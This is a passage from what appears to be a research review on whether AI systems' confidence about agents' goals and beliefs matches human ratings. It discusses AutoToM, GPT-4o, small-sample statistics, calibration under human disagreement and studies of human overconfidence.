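*Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils* illustrates the general mistake with a butterfly that lands on one kind of plant and lays 50 eggs, then lands on another kind and lays 50 more. The butterfly made only two choices, so a researcher has two observations and can say only that its preference for the first plant is between 0.01 and 0.99. A researcher who counts each egg as an observation has 100 and wrongly narrows the range to between 0.40 and 0.60.

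For the food-truck beliefs, the correlation was 0.78. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 0.72 to 0.83 if there are 219 independent points, and 0.67 to 0.86 if there are 73. Baker and colleagues instead repeatedly split the set of whole scenarios at random, and report 0.72 to 0.85. But the scenarios fall into seven types. When the researchers averaged within types, the correlation for desires was 0.97 over 21 points. If the number of independent cases is closer to seven, the 95% interval around 0.97 runs from 0.80 to almost 1.

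A common remedy is to resample whole scenes, with all their ratings, when estimating the margin of error. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the same method to questions that share a text and to repeated answers to the same question. But resampling can't make up for having too few scenes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual error margins, which rely on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

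Small samples also make calibration hard to judge. If a machine makes 100 independent inferences with 0.8 confidence and 65 are right, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the machine is clearly overconfident. If it makes only 20 and 13 are right, the share is the same but the margin is about 21 points, so the machine may well be calibrated.

Having few scenes reduces the precision of the correlation of entropies most, because each scene supplies only one pair of values. A correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.72 with the 19 paths of the food-cart experiment, and from 0.28 to 0.51 with 200 scenes.

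Adding more raters doesn't solve this problem. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that a brain response to the words "chair", "house" and "tree" doesn't establish a finding about nouns in general. Similarly, ratings from a thousand people would show precisely how people judge the 19 paths they rated, but not how they judge goals in general. Cumlin suggests at least 50 items and three ratings of each for estimating a ceiling, which seems a sensible minimum here too.

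### Scoring against the full spread of answers

The ceiling is calculated as if differences between people were noise around a true mean. But people sometimes really disagree, and the mean can then describe a view that nobody holds. Several researchers therefore argue for comparing machines with the whole spread of human answers.

When no independent truth is available, researchers often measure calibration by counting the most popular answer as right. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this method is flawed. They tested it on pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether, given the first sentence, the second was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. For one pair, about whether a woman making a design on a loom is sewing, the votes were 35, 34 and 31.

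A predictor that reported exactly these shares for every pair would model human opinion perfectly. Its top answer would always be the majority's, so it would count as right every time, but its average confidence would be only about 0.75, giving it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had a better ECE of 0.14, even though it matched people far less well.

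Baan and colleagues then softened all of RoBERTa's probabilities by the same factor, a standard correction for overconfidence. Its ECE fell to 0.03, but its average distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer of its predictions matched them perfectly. Distance here is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences (0.16 for the timid machine in the maze and 0.08 for the bold one). To see what a good result would look like, the researchers also drew 20 of the 100 votes for each pair and compared these small panels with the full set. Both versions of RoBERTa were much further from the human shares than the panels were.

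This is a strong argument against treating the majority answer as the truth, but it doesn't apply when the agent's actual goal is on record. Researchers can then measure calibration against that goal, so an inference can be right even if most people would reject it.

In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people to rate items from nine tests of common sense and social reasoning, two of them about inferring mental states. Each item had one official answer, but participants agreed with it only 69.7% of the time on average. They used one slider from 0 to 100 for their judgment and another for their confidence in it. Many were highly confident in judgments near the middle of the scale, so these ratings often reflected a matter of degree rather than doubt.

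The researchers recommend recording both how answers vary across people and how sure each person is, because neither measure can replace the other. Their example is The Dress, a photograph of a dress that people see in different colours. The average answer suggests great uncertainty, but individual viewers are quite adamant about what they see.

The Wasserstein distance is one way to compare whole spreads of ratings. It measures how far ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one spread into the other. Suppose a machine gives goal A a probability of 0.60. If every person also says 0.60, the distance is zero. If 60% of people say 1 and 40% say 0, the mean is still 0.60 but the distance is 0.48. No single number can match a group split like this, so the machine would have to predict how many people will give each answer.

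One objection is that measuring the spread of people's answers costs more than measuring the mean, because it takes more raters. If opinion is evenly split between two answers, three raters will all agree one time in four, and the scene will appear to have no disagreement. Baan and colleagues admit that most collections of ratings are too small for their method, but argue that more ratings are worth the expense.

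It is also hard to know which differences among raters a model should match, because some raters are careless and others misread the question. Ying and colleagues distinguish scenes in which the evidence is ambiguous from tasks in which people disagree about what is being asked, and only disagreement over ambiguous evidence reveals much about mental-state inference. Raters from another country or age group might also divide differently, and the overall spread of a sample may not describe the subgroups within it.

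Researchers often ask a language model the same question many times to get a spread of answers, but Inoshita and colleagues stress that this spread is not the same as disagreement among people with different backgrounds and perceptions. The spread depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. In their tests, raising the temperature brought all four language models' judgments closer to people's overall. A closer match can therefore come from added randomness, even if the model is no better at identifying the cases on which people disagree.

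Matching human disagreement is not always desirable. Ying and colleagues accept that copying human errors may be counterproductive in tasks that have a standard of correctness, such as proving theorems. Inferring goals falls between these tasks and those with no correct answer, because there is usually a fact about what the agent wanted, but an observer often cannot check it.

A machine can usefully report both how people's opinions would divide and how likely it is to be right, but Baan and colleagues argued in 2024 that it should not use the same numbers for both. If it gives A and B 0.5 each, a user can't tell whether people would be divided or the machine's inference is uncertain. Baan and colleagues suggest using the probabilities for the predicted division of opinion and training a separate component to estimate the chance of error. A machine could then report that 60% of observers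 would say the agent wants A, and that its inference that the agent wants A has an 80% chance of being right.

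## What the comparisons have found

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison with the classic human ratings by testing AutoToM and three language models on scenes from the maze and food-truck studies. Other researchers have checked whether GPT-4o's answers about actions and minds are consistent with each other, asked people and machines to rate the same sentences about an agent's beliefs, and shown language models pictures of agents at work.

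The language models in these tests came out between 2023 and early 2025 and are several generations old, so their low scores are weak evidence about current systems. The tests also show how much the results depend on the scenes, the wording and the measure of agreement, which should remain relevant for longer than the scores.

### Mazes and food trucks in words

Zhang and colleagues took six scenes from the maze study, the ones for which the original article plots people's ratings, and seven from the food-truck study, one for each type of scene. They turned each scene into a caption that describes the layout, what the agent can see and how it moves, but not its goals or beliefs.

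AutoToM's posterior served as its confidence, and its prompts included the assumption that agents are roughly rational. The other systems were GPT-4o, o3-mini-high and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. All three read the same captions as AutoToM. For the mazes, the researchers asked them for the probability of each goal at each step. For the food trucks, they asked for ratings on a 7-point scale, like those people had given. The correlations with people's ratings were:

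| | AutoToM | GPT-4o | o3-mini-high | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals (maze) | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Desires (food trucks) | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Beliefs (food trucks) | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

In the maze, where the agent can see everything, both reasoning models matched people's judgments slightly better than AutoToM did. High scores here don't require much understanding of the agent, since a rule based only on the latest step scored 0.96 in the original experiment.

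The food-truck scenes are harder because the student can't see behind the building. AutoToM had the highest correlations for both desires and beliefs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its confidence estimates "closely mirror human inference patterns".

The comparison with GPT-4o is the most informative, because AutoToM uses GPT-4o for all its estimates. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for its ratings directly, the correlation was 0.30 for desires and 0.04 for beliefs. When AutoToM asked it smaller questions and combined the answers with Bayes' rule, the correlations rose to 0.88 and 0.73.

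AutoToM also came fairly close to the hand-built model of Baker and colleagues, whose correlations were 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs over 73 scenarios. Nobody had to program the campus into AutoToM or fit β to people's ratings. For desires, a better comparison is the 0.97 that Baker and colleagues' model reached when they averaged their results within scene types, because AutoToM's test had one scene of each type.

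The motion heuristic, which does not represent beliefs at all, scored 0.77 for beliefs in the original study, so AutoToM's 0.73 is not enough to show that it tracks what the student believes. AutoToM did, however, reach a score that GPT-4o and o3-mini-high failed to reach when asked directly.

They may have failed because they rated what was really behind the building instead of what the student had expected to find there. In the original study, the reduced model that assumes the student already knows where the trucks are had a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs. But a correlation near zero can have many causes, and finding the cause here would require the ratings for each scene.

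Matching people's ratings is also a different skill from picking the right answer. Zhang and colleagues gave the same systems about 300 two-choice questions about the beliefs of people looking for things at home, such as the question about Mark and the salmon. AutoToM answered 97% correctly, o3-mini-high 89%, Gemini 73% and GPT-4o 56%. Although o3-mini-high did much better than Gemini on these questions, its belief ratings for the food trucks were almost unrelated to people's, while Gemini's were moderately related.

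### How much seven scenes can settle

Each food-truck scene has three ratings of desire and three of belief, so seven scenes should give 21 points for each correlation. The significance levels that Zhang and colleagues report are consistent with this number. They mark o3-mini-high's correlation of 0.52 as significant at the 5% level, which requires at least 15 points. With more than 27 points, Gemini's 0.60 would be significant at the 0.1% level, but they don't mark it as such.

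If the 21 points were independent, the rough 95% intervals for the belief correlations would be 0.44 to 0.88 for AutoToM and 0.23 to 0.82 for Gemini. If the two correlations came from separate samples, the gap between them would be only about 0.7 standard errors, so the test doesn't establish that AutoToM is closer to people than Gemini is. By the same rough method, their gap on desires is about 2.1 standard errors, and AutoToM's lead over GPT-4o and o3-mini-high on beliefs is about 2.7, so those differences are more likely to be real.

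But three ratings of one scene are not independent. If each of the seven scenes counts as one case, AutoToM's interval for beliefs runs from −0.05 to 0.96, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

The choice of scenes adds to the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues say they used one scene of each type because scenes of the same type were hard to tell apart in words and people's desire ratings hardly varied among them. But people's belief ratings depended more on the details of a scene, so a different set of seven scenes could have given a noticeably different correlation.

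The claim of human-like confidence also needs evidence of how sure the system was, which a correlation doesn't provide. Zhang and colleagues' scatter plots show each model's confidence in a hypothesis on the horizontal axis and people's ratings on the vertical axis, so a slope below 1 would mean that AutoToM is bolder than people. The researchers don't report a slope or an average difference for the plots, and they don't compare the entropy of AutoToM's answers with that of people's answers scene by scene.

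For the food-truck beliefs, even a perfect match in level would be hard to interpret. People rated how strongly the student believed something, while a posterior over yes-or-no beliefs measures the system's uncertainty about what the student believes.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than Zhang and colleagues make. AutoToM's confidence tends to be higher where people's ratings are higher, including in scenes where the agent can't see everything. It remains unclear whether AutoToM's confidence is as high as people's, and whether it falls in the same scenes.

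### Captions and published answers

People in the original studies watched animations, whereas the machines were given captions. A caption's writer decides what to mention. If the caption says that the Lebanese truck comes into view just before the student turns back, the writer has already picked out the moment that matters, which a viewer would have had to notice. Captions also state what the student can see from each place, which the hand-built model had to compute from the student's position. And unless a caption gives distances, its reader can't judge how much effort a detour takes.

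All four systems read the same captions, so AutoToM got no more information than the others, but the wording may still have suited some systems better. AutoToM splits a text into separate actions and judges how likely each one is, which works best if the caption describes the path as a few meaningful steps.

The wording of a description can have a large effect on how closely a model's ratings match people's. In the study of belief sentences by Ying and colleagues, GPT-4o received an image of a puzzle and a description of the player's moves. When the description listed only the moves, such as five steps to the right, the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's was 0.28. When it also identified the boxes the player was passing or approaching and the gems behind doors, the correlation rose to 0.48, although the moves were the same. Testing AutoToM with several captions per scene would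 show how much its results depend on the captions' wording.

Another concern is that these language models may have been trained on the published studies. The maze and food-truck articles appeared years before the models were trained, and both describe in prose what people inferred in the best-known scenes. A model might have learned from them, for instance, that a student who walks past the Korean truck, sees the Lebanese one and turns back probably wanted Mexican food.

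Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, also tested models on scenes from published experiments. They think it extremely unlikely that the models had trained on the answers, because the human ratings are usually in separate data files and someone would have to match them to the images by hand, for very little gain. This is a good argument about tables of ratings, but it doesn't cover conclusions that an article states in plain words.

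GPT-4o's results suggest that exposure to people's answers didn't help it much with the food trucks, since a model that had memorised them would have scored above 0.04 on beliefs. Exposure is harder to rule out as an explanation for the maze results, because every system did well and the article displays the ratings for all six scenes. New scenes with newly collected ratings would remove the doubt, as would changing the cover story while keeping the logic of a scene intact, which is close to what Muchovej and colleagues tried.

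### GPT-4o in two matching worlds

Muchovej and colleagues also used the scene with the box and the distant basket, and the film festival that replaced it, to test whether GPT-4o's answers carry over from one setting to another. Each fruit corresponds to a film genre, and walking to the basket corresponds to waiting for a film that starts in 90 minutes instead of seeing one that starts in 5. Each of the 243 combinations in one setting therefore has a counterpart in the other.

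The researchers first compared GPT-4o's predictions of what the man would do with those of a simple rule for a rational agent. Under the rule, he goes to the basket only if he believes that the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he likes. GPT-4o's predictions matched the rule's in 87% of the fruit combinations but only 60% of the film combinations.

GPT-4o's 87% is only slightly better than the 85% it would have scored by always answering "box". Under the rule, the distant option is the rational choice in 36 of the 243 combinations. Going by the percentages, GPT-4o chose the basket in 34 of those 36, so it did take beliefs and desires into account, but it also chose the basket in 29 cases where the man had no reason to cross the room. In the film world, it chose the later film in all 36 cases where that was rational and in 97 where it was not.

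GPT-4o therefore treated the wait as much less of a deterrent than the walk. Muchovej and colleagues suggest that agreement dropped because the deterrent changed from effort to time.

Part of the difference may be reasonable, because the two worlds don't match perfectly. A man who likes apples and dislikes oranges can take just an apple from a box that holds both. A man who likes action films and dislikes romance can't watch only the action in a film that combines them, so he may prefer to wait for a pure action film. That could justify the later film in 18 of the combinations. If a man who likes both genres would wait for a film that combines them, that could justify another 18. Most of the 97 would still be unexplained.

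In the next test, GPT-4o used the man's actions to infer his beliefs when told his desires, his desires when told his beliefs, and both together when told neither. The table gives the correlation between its answers in the two worlds. It also gives the results of a check that Muchovej and colleagues call validity. They took the beliefs or desires that GPT-4o had inferred and looked up what it predicted a man with those beliefs and desires would do. The inference passes if the predicted action is the one GPT-4o was trying to explain.

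| GPT-4o's answers about | Correlation between the two worlds | Inferences that pass, fruit | Inferences that pass, films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.48 | | |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 78% | 81% |
| Desires | 0.18 | 58% | 83% |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 56% | 89% |

If GPT-4o applied one model of the mind to both worlds, the correlations should be close to 1. Its inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well from one world to the other, but its inferences about desires hardly carried over at all.

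The researchers asked about both possible actions in each situation, so an observer who ignored what the man did and always inferred the same beliefs and desires would pass the validity check about half the time. By that standard, GPT-4o did very poorly in the fruit world, passing 58% of the time for desires and 56% for beliefs and desires together. Its results for the films were well above half. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions of actions are unrelated to its inferences about minds, which seems too strong for the films.

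These findings affect how to read GPT-4o's probabilities. A posterior must be consistent with the action predictions it comes from. Suppose a language model predicts that the man will go to the basket with probability 0.8 if he dislikes apples and 0.2 if he likes them. Seeing him go to the basket should then raise the model's probability that he dislikes apples, and seeing him go to the box should lower it. If that probability started at 0.5, it should become 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

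Suppose that the model, when asked directly, puts the probability that the man dislikes apples at 0.4 after the basket and 0.6 after the box. These numbers can't be posteriors derived from the model's own action predictions, because those predictions imply that the basket raises the probability and the box lowers it, whatever the prior.

GPT-4o showed this kind of mismatch on the stricter test. As an earlier section described, the beliefs and desires it inferred directly in the fruit world did not correlate positively with those calculated from its action predictions with Bayes' rule. A probability from such a model might still be a useful score if it tracks people's ratings or the truth in the scenes at hand. But a user can't assume that it reflects the evidence as a posterior would, or that it will behave the same way when the scenes involve films instead of fruit.

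Muchovej and colleagues didn't test whether people would do better, because they aimed to judge GPT-4o by its own logic, and their human-like model is a set of rules. People are probably not perfectly consistent either. That would matter for a claim that GPT-4o is less coherent than people, but it doesn't affect whether GPT-4o's numbers are posteriors.

AutoToM avoids part of the problem. It asks GPT-4o how likely an action is under each hypothesis about a person's mind, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the mental state from the action, so the action predictions and the inference can't contradict each other within one calculation. Any instability in the likelihoods would still affect the inferences, and GPT-4o's action predictions in the two worlds correlated at only 0.48. Running AutoToM on both worlds would show how much of the inconsistency Bayes' rule removes.

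### Rating sentences about a player's beliefs

Ying and colleagues tested whether machines judge sentences about what someone thinks, such as "the player thinks a key might be in box 3", the way people do. They used 20 animated puzzles in which a player, who may not know where the keys are, looks for them in boxes to reach one of four gems.

One group of people wrote sentences about what the player believed at the start and end. For each puzzle, the researchers selected three of these sentences and added two from other puzzles that seemed implausible for this one. At several points in each animation, almost 200 other people then rated how likely each sentence was to be true, from 1 to 7.

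The researchers compared these ratings with their threshold model, which counts the player as believing something if the player's probability for it is high enough. They also tested two reduced versions of the model, GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The language models received the same instructions as people, an image or video of the puzzle, and one of the written descriptions. Some prompts also included people's ratings of the puzzle's other four sentences.

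| | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold model | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Player only moves closer to the gem | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Player knows where every key is | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, narrative and human ratings | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, narrative | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, list of moves | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best version | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

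The threshold model had an advantage because the researchers fitted its thresholds and β to the ratings. That doesn't explain its lead, because the correlation was still 0.71 when they used the worst thresholds in the range they had searched.

The language models were worse at inferring the player's initial beliefs than current ones. Current beliefs often follow from what the player has just seen. For example, a player who has just found a box empty knows it is empty. But the models have to work out initial beliefs from the player's choices.

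In one puzzle, the player walks away from box 3, opens box 2, finds it empty and heads back toward box 3. At first, people thought it fairly likely that the player believed box 3 was empty. Once the player turned back, people became less confident that the player believed this now and, to a smaller extent, that the player had believed it at the start. The player might have been sure box 3 was empty and then reconsidered, or might only have thought box 2 was the better choice. The threshold model's ratings moved in the same way as people's, but GPT-4o's often didn't move in the same direction.

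GPT-4o also gave ratings of 0.8 or more to many sentences that people found quite unlikely. Ying and colleagues suggest that language models have trouble taking account of evidence against a belief. This is worse than random error for someone who relies on such ratings, because a high rating from GPT-4o was little help in telling plausible claims from implausible ones.

Ying and colleagues also ran a test that didn't use people's ratings. For every sentence people had written, they compared the score a model gave it in the puzzle it described with the model's average score for it in puzzles that had the same map but a different path. A good observer should usually score the sentence higher in the puzzle it described. The threshold model did so for 71% of the sentences about current beliefs and 70% of those about initial beliefs. GPT-4o did so for 59% and 38%, with ties counted as failures.

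Showing GPT-4o examples of people's ratings of other sentences raised its overall correlation from 0.48 to 0.52. But for sentences about initial beliefs that contained words like "likely" or "uncertain", the correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.01. There were few such sentences, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the overall correlation can rise even when the correlation for one type of sentence falls sharply.

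### Close in order, different in level

The same study is unusual in reporting both the correlation between the ratings and how far apart they were. With hand-checked translations of the sentences into its formal language, the threshold model's correlation rose to 0.81. Its ratings differed from people's by a mean of 0.195 in absolute terms on a scale from 0 to 1, more than one step on the 7-point scale.

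The reduced model in which the player only moves closer to the gem had a correlation of just 0.47 in this analysis. Yet its mean absolute difference was 0.200, practically the same as the full model's. For current beliefs, it was slightly closer to people than the full model, at 0.185 against 0.193. The two models therefore look equally good by the size of their errors, although the full model looks far better by correlation.

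The likely reason is that, as Ying and colleagues observe, the full model used the ends of the scale, which their participants tended to avoid. Such extreme answers produce a large absolute error whenever the model is wrong, and some error even when it is right, if people answer 0.8 where it answers 1.

Ying and colleagues doubt that β caused this, because lower values, which make the model less certain, fitted people's judgments worse. But they chose β by correlation, which doesn't measure how confident the model is overall. A lower β could have brought the model's confidence closer to people's while only slightly reducing the correlation, which for current beliefs ranged only from 0.75 to 0.81 across the values they tried.

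They suggest instead that people may be unsure where the threshold for a word like "believes" lies. For example, if a player's degree of belief in something is 0.75, a model with a fixed threshold of 0.75 counts "the player believes it" as simply true, while a person might find that only partly right. Averaging people's ratings may also make them look moderate, since a mix of top and bottom ratings has a moderate mean.

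Some disagreements between the threshold model and people came from different meanings of "know", and could arise even when both agreed completely on what the player believed and how firmly. In one puzzle, the player walks confidently past two boxes toward a third. The model counts any true belief as knowledge, so it gave a fairly high probability that the player knew where the red key was. People thought it more likely that the player did not know, apparently because the player hadn't looked yet. For sentences about what the player initially knew, the model's correlation with people was only 0.31.

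People also missed some inferences. In the same puzzle, the player opened box 1 first, which implies that they had thought it the most likely place for a red key. The model therefore ruled out that the player had initially favoured box 2, but people's ratings of that claim went up. In this case, closer agreement with people would have made the model's inference less accurate.

Agreement was much higher in an easier version of the task. Ying and colleagues had earlier tested a similar model on 18 puzzles in which the player knows where all the keys are, and found correlations of 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for sentences about beliefs. Agreement fell when the player could be unsure or mistaken. It similarly fell from the maze to the food trucks for every system that Zhang and colleagues tested.

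### Pictures instead of captions

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues gave five language models that can read images scenes from published experiments, including two on inferring mental states. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4V, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and three smaller, openly available ones.

In the first experiment, pictures showed an astronaut crossing different kinds of terrain to collect care packages. Participants had rated how hard each terrain was for the astronaut to cross and how rewarding each package was. Someone who takes a long way round a swamp probably finds it hard to cross, and someone who crosses it anyway must badly want what is on the other side.

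The models' ratings were only weakly related to people's. The regression coefficients, where 0 means no relation, ranged from −0.24 to 0.16 for costs and from −0.02 to 0.39 for rewards. Claude 3 Opus had the highest coefficient, 0.39 for rewards (95% interval 0.11 to 0.66). Two of the smaller models gave the same rating every time to one of the two kinds of question, so those answers contained no information about confidence.

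The second experiment used 24 pictures of two figures in a grid. A red figure tries to reach a star within ten steps, and a blue figure pushes or pulls boxes to help or hinder the red one. Observers rated the blue figure from 0 (definitely hindering) to 100 (definitely helping), with 50 labelled "unsure", so the scale measured their own confidence more directly than the food-truck scales did.

People agreed closely about these scenes, with a coefficient of 0.93 between individuals' ratings and the average. The best model had a coefficient of 0.19. Claude 3 Opus had −0.25, so it leaned slightly toward hindering where people saw helping. GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus did a little better when asked whether the red figure would have succeeded on its own, with coefficients of 0.15 and 0.17, compared with 0.83 for people.

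These results are weaker evidence about mental-state inference than they seem. Most of the models couldn't reliably count the astronaut's packages, and even the two largest had trouble counting the boxes in the grid, though there were never more than three. A model that misreads the picture will misjudge the intention however well it reasons. Each scene was also a single still image, and the researchers suspect the models would have done better with realistic pictures of people.

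The models also had almost no space to reason before answering. To get a plain number, the researchers limited GPT-4V's answers in these two experiments to a single token (a word or piece of a word). Claude 3 Opus could write at most six tokens. The reasoning models that came close to people on the maze captions could reason about the scene at length before answering.

Replacing pictures with text doesn't always help. When Ying and colleagues gave GPT-4o a formal description of each puzzle instead of an image, along with the same narrative and human ratings, its correlation for initial beliefs fell from 0.41 to 0.20. The description contained everything in the picture, but in a notation designed for planning programs. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found that changing even a few characters in a prompt could alter the models' ratings of the astronaut, probably because it changed how the text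 was divided into tokens. A model whose confidence shifts for such reasons can match people's ratings in one version of a test but not in another, even when the agent does the same thing in both.

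## Whether human confidence is the right standard

If a machine's confidence matches people's, does that make it warranted? The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. People infer goals and beliefs roughly as a rational observer would.
2. When people rate a hypothesis, they report the probability they have arrived at.
3. Therefore, a machine that gives the same numbers as people has warranted confidence.

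The close fit between inverse planning models and human ratings gives some support to the claim that people reason rationally. But the argument for using human confidence as the standard also assumes that people's prior beliefs about agents are accurate. Suppose everyone thinks that 80% of the students who walk to the library on a Sunday want to borrow a book, when only half do. They then see one of these students carrying an empty bag, which is twice as likely if the student wants to borrow a book. Bayes' rule raises their confidence from 80% to 89%, but only 67% of the students with empty bags want to borrow a book. Although the observers reason correctly and agree with one another, they are overconfident by 22 percentage points.

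### How sure people are about each other

*The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990) reports five studies in which people predicted which of two responses a particular peer would give in various situations, and gave a probability with each prediction. Some judged a student they had just met and interviewed, and others judged their own roommate (Open Textbooks, *Overconfidence*, 2016). When the researchers compared the predictions with the peers' own responses, they found that people were overconfident about both strangers and roommates. Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, writes that confidence exceeded accuracy by roughly 10 to 15% over more than 10,000 judgments, including predictions people made about themselves.

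In a newer study of attitudes, *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness*, Payne, Bird and Catmur (2025) told 142 Americans one opinion of a real survey respondent and asked them to guess, on a 5-point scale, how strongly the same person agreed with a related statement. Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They guessed exactly right 44% of the time when they shared the opinion they had been told, and 38% of the time when they didn't. Their mean confidence was 73 and 71, respectively.

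The difference between 73 and 44 doesn't measure overconfidence, because the confidence scale ran from "not confident at all" to "extremely confident" and 73 isn't a stated probability. A participant who expected to be close may have felt confident without expecting an exact match. Comparing the two groups of respondents is more informative, because accuracy fell by 6 points and confidence by only 2. Confidence also correlated only weakly with accuracy, averaging about 0.3 for like-minded respondents and 0.16 for the others. In an earlier study described in PsyPost's *People are overconfident in their ability to predict the beliefs*, when people were more confident about those they disagreed with, they were more likely to be wrong.

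Knowing someone well can raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, Swann and Gill (1997) asked one member of each dating couple to predict the other's answers to four questionnaires. The predictors' mean confidence was 78% to 82%. More confident predictors were more accurate about their partner's self-esteem (correlation 0.53), but not reliably so about sexual history, self-rated abilities or favourite activities (−0.09 to 0.17). People who were more involved in the relationship were more confident on all four questionnaires but no more accurate on any. Swann and Gill suggest that a rich impression of someone makes people confident even when its details have no bearing on the question. For example, someone whose partner goes to church regularly may feel sure that the partner has had few lovers.

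An older experiment by Stuart Oskamp, which Plous recounts, shows the same thing happening as people get more information. Psychologists and students read a man's life story in four parts and answered the same multiple-choice questions about him after each part. After the first part, they answered 26% of the questions correctly, and their confidence was 33%. Their confidence rose with each part but their accuracy did not improve significantly, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. People watching an alien in a maze also become more confident as it walks, but they have better reason to, because many of its steps are evidence for one goal over another.

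Ames and Kammrath (2004), in *Mind-Reading and Metacognition*, studied how well people judge their own skill at reading others. They paired 164 business students for a negotiation. Afterwards, the students rated their own and their partner's intentions and estimated how they ranked among their classmates at telling what a partner was thinking. Estimated and actual rank correlated at only 0.16. The least accurate quarter placed themselves at the 60th percentile on average, but were actually at the 12th.

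That gap follows almost automatically from the weak correlation. The most accurate quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile, so nearly everyone gave a similar answer, and the worst performers were bound to overestimate their rank the most. The study also concerns what Moore and Healy call overplacement, ranking oneself too high, which they distinguish from overprecision, being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Only overprecision is a fault in the kind of confidence that a machine might copy. Still, the result is a reason not to give more weight to raters who think they are good at reading people. Students with higher narcissism scores ranked themselves higher but were no more accurate.

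People are probably overconfident about others partly because they seldom find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence, according to Plous. Payne and colleagues told some participants the right answers to eight of their mistakes. These participants were then less confident about other respondents than participants who got no feedback, but they weren't more accurate, and their confidence was no better a guide to which guesses were right.

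### Whether this carries over to simple scenes

A roommate's choice depends on the roommate's tastes, history and view of the situation, much of which the observer doesn't know. In a maze, the goals are marked, the walls are visible and the researchers supply the list of answers. The observer has fewer ways to go wrong, so overconfidence of 10 to 15% about roommates doesn't imply equal overconfidence about aliens in a maze.

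How well people's confidence matches their accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the question. In an experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, hardly better than chance, but were 68% confident. According to Plous's summary of their work on two-choice questions, overconfidence shrinks as accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, and people often become underconfident above that. If goal inference follows this pattern, people will be too confident about the goal of an alien whose path is ambiguous and not confident enough when the alien has almost reached its goal. Lowering all their confidence ratings by the same amount would then make the ratings more accurate in ambiguous scenes but less accurate in clear ones.

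There is also evidence that people can be fairly well calibrated when they judge social situations. *A Quick Measure of Theory of Mind in Autistic Adults* plotted accuracy against confidence for autistic and non-autistic adults on a short test with social and physical questions. On the social questions, both groups were highly accurate when they were 90 to 100% confident, and accuracy fell roughly in step with confidence, although the two groups' curves differed. Each person answered only six social questions, so the curves describe groups, not individuals.

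These studies are hard to apply mainly because they measure the overconfidence of individuals, whereas researchers usually compare machines with the mean rating of a group. Suppose 15 observers choose between two goals, and each gives 0.9 to the goal they favour and is right 70% of the time. Each is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If their mistakes are independent, they will usually disagree, and the mean rating of the more popular goal will be only about 0.66. That goal will be the right one 95% of the time, so the group's mean is much too low. If the observers all make the same mistakes, they will always agree, and the mean will be 0.9 for a goal that is right 70% of the time.

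People who watch the same animation probably share some mistakes but not all, so their mean rating could be too high or too low. In the food-cart experiment, people's mean ratings appear to have been more cautious than the model's, although how the researchers converted the ratings may explain part of the difference. So the studies of roommates and dating couples cast doubt on whether human confidence is warranted in general, but they don't show whether the classic ratings are too high, too low or accurate.

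### Whether ratings are posterior probabilities

A person could reason well about an agent and still give ratings that aren't probabilities, and a high correlation between those ratings and a model's wouldn't reveal that.

Psychologists have studied how confidence relates to probability mostly with visual judgment tasks. According to the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, a person's confidence in a choice is the posterior probability that the choice is correct. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested this hypothesis against six alternatives. Sixty people looked at noisy images of handwritten digits, decided which digit from 1 to 8 they had seen, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

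The researchers couldn't observe how strongly each image supported each digit in a person's mind, so they substituted the activity of RTNet, a neural network they had built to make human-like decisions about images. They then calculated confidence from this activity with each of the seven rules and checked which rule best predicted people's ratings.

The rule that fit best was the difference in raw evidence between the two leading digits, before any conversion to probabilities. The posterior of the chosen digit fit worst, 81 points behind on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit on which a gap of 10 is considerable. Two rules that compare posteriors came much closer. The leading digit's posterior minus the average of the others was 12 points behind, and the difference between the two highest posteriors was 16 behind.

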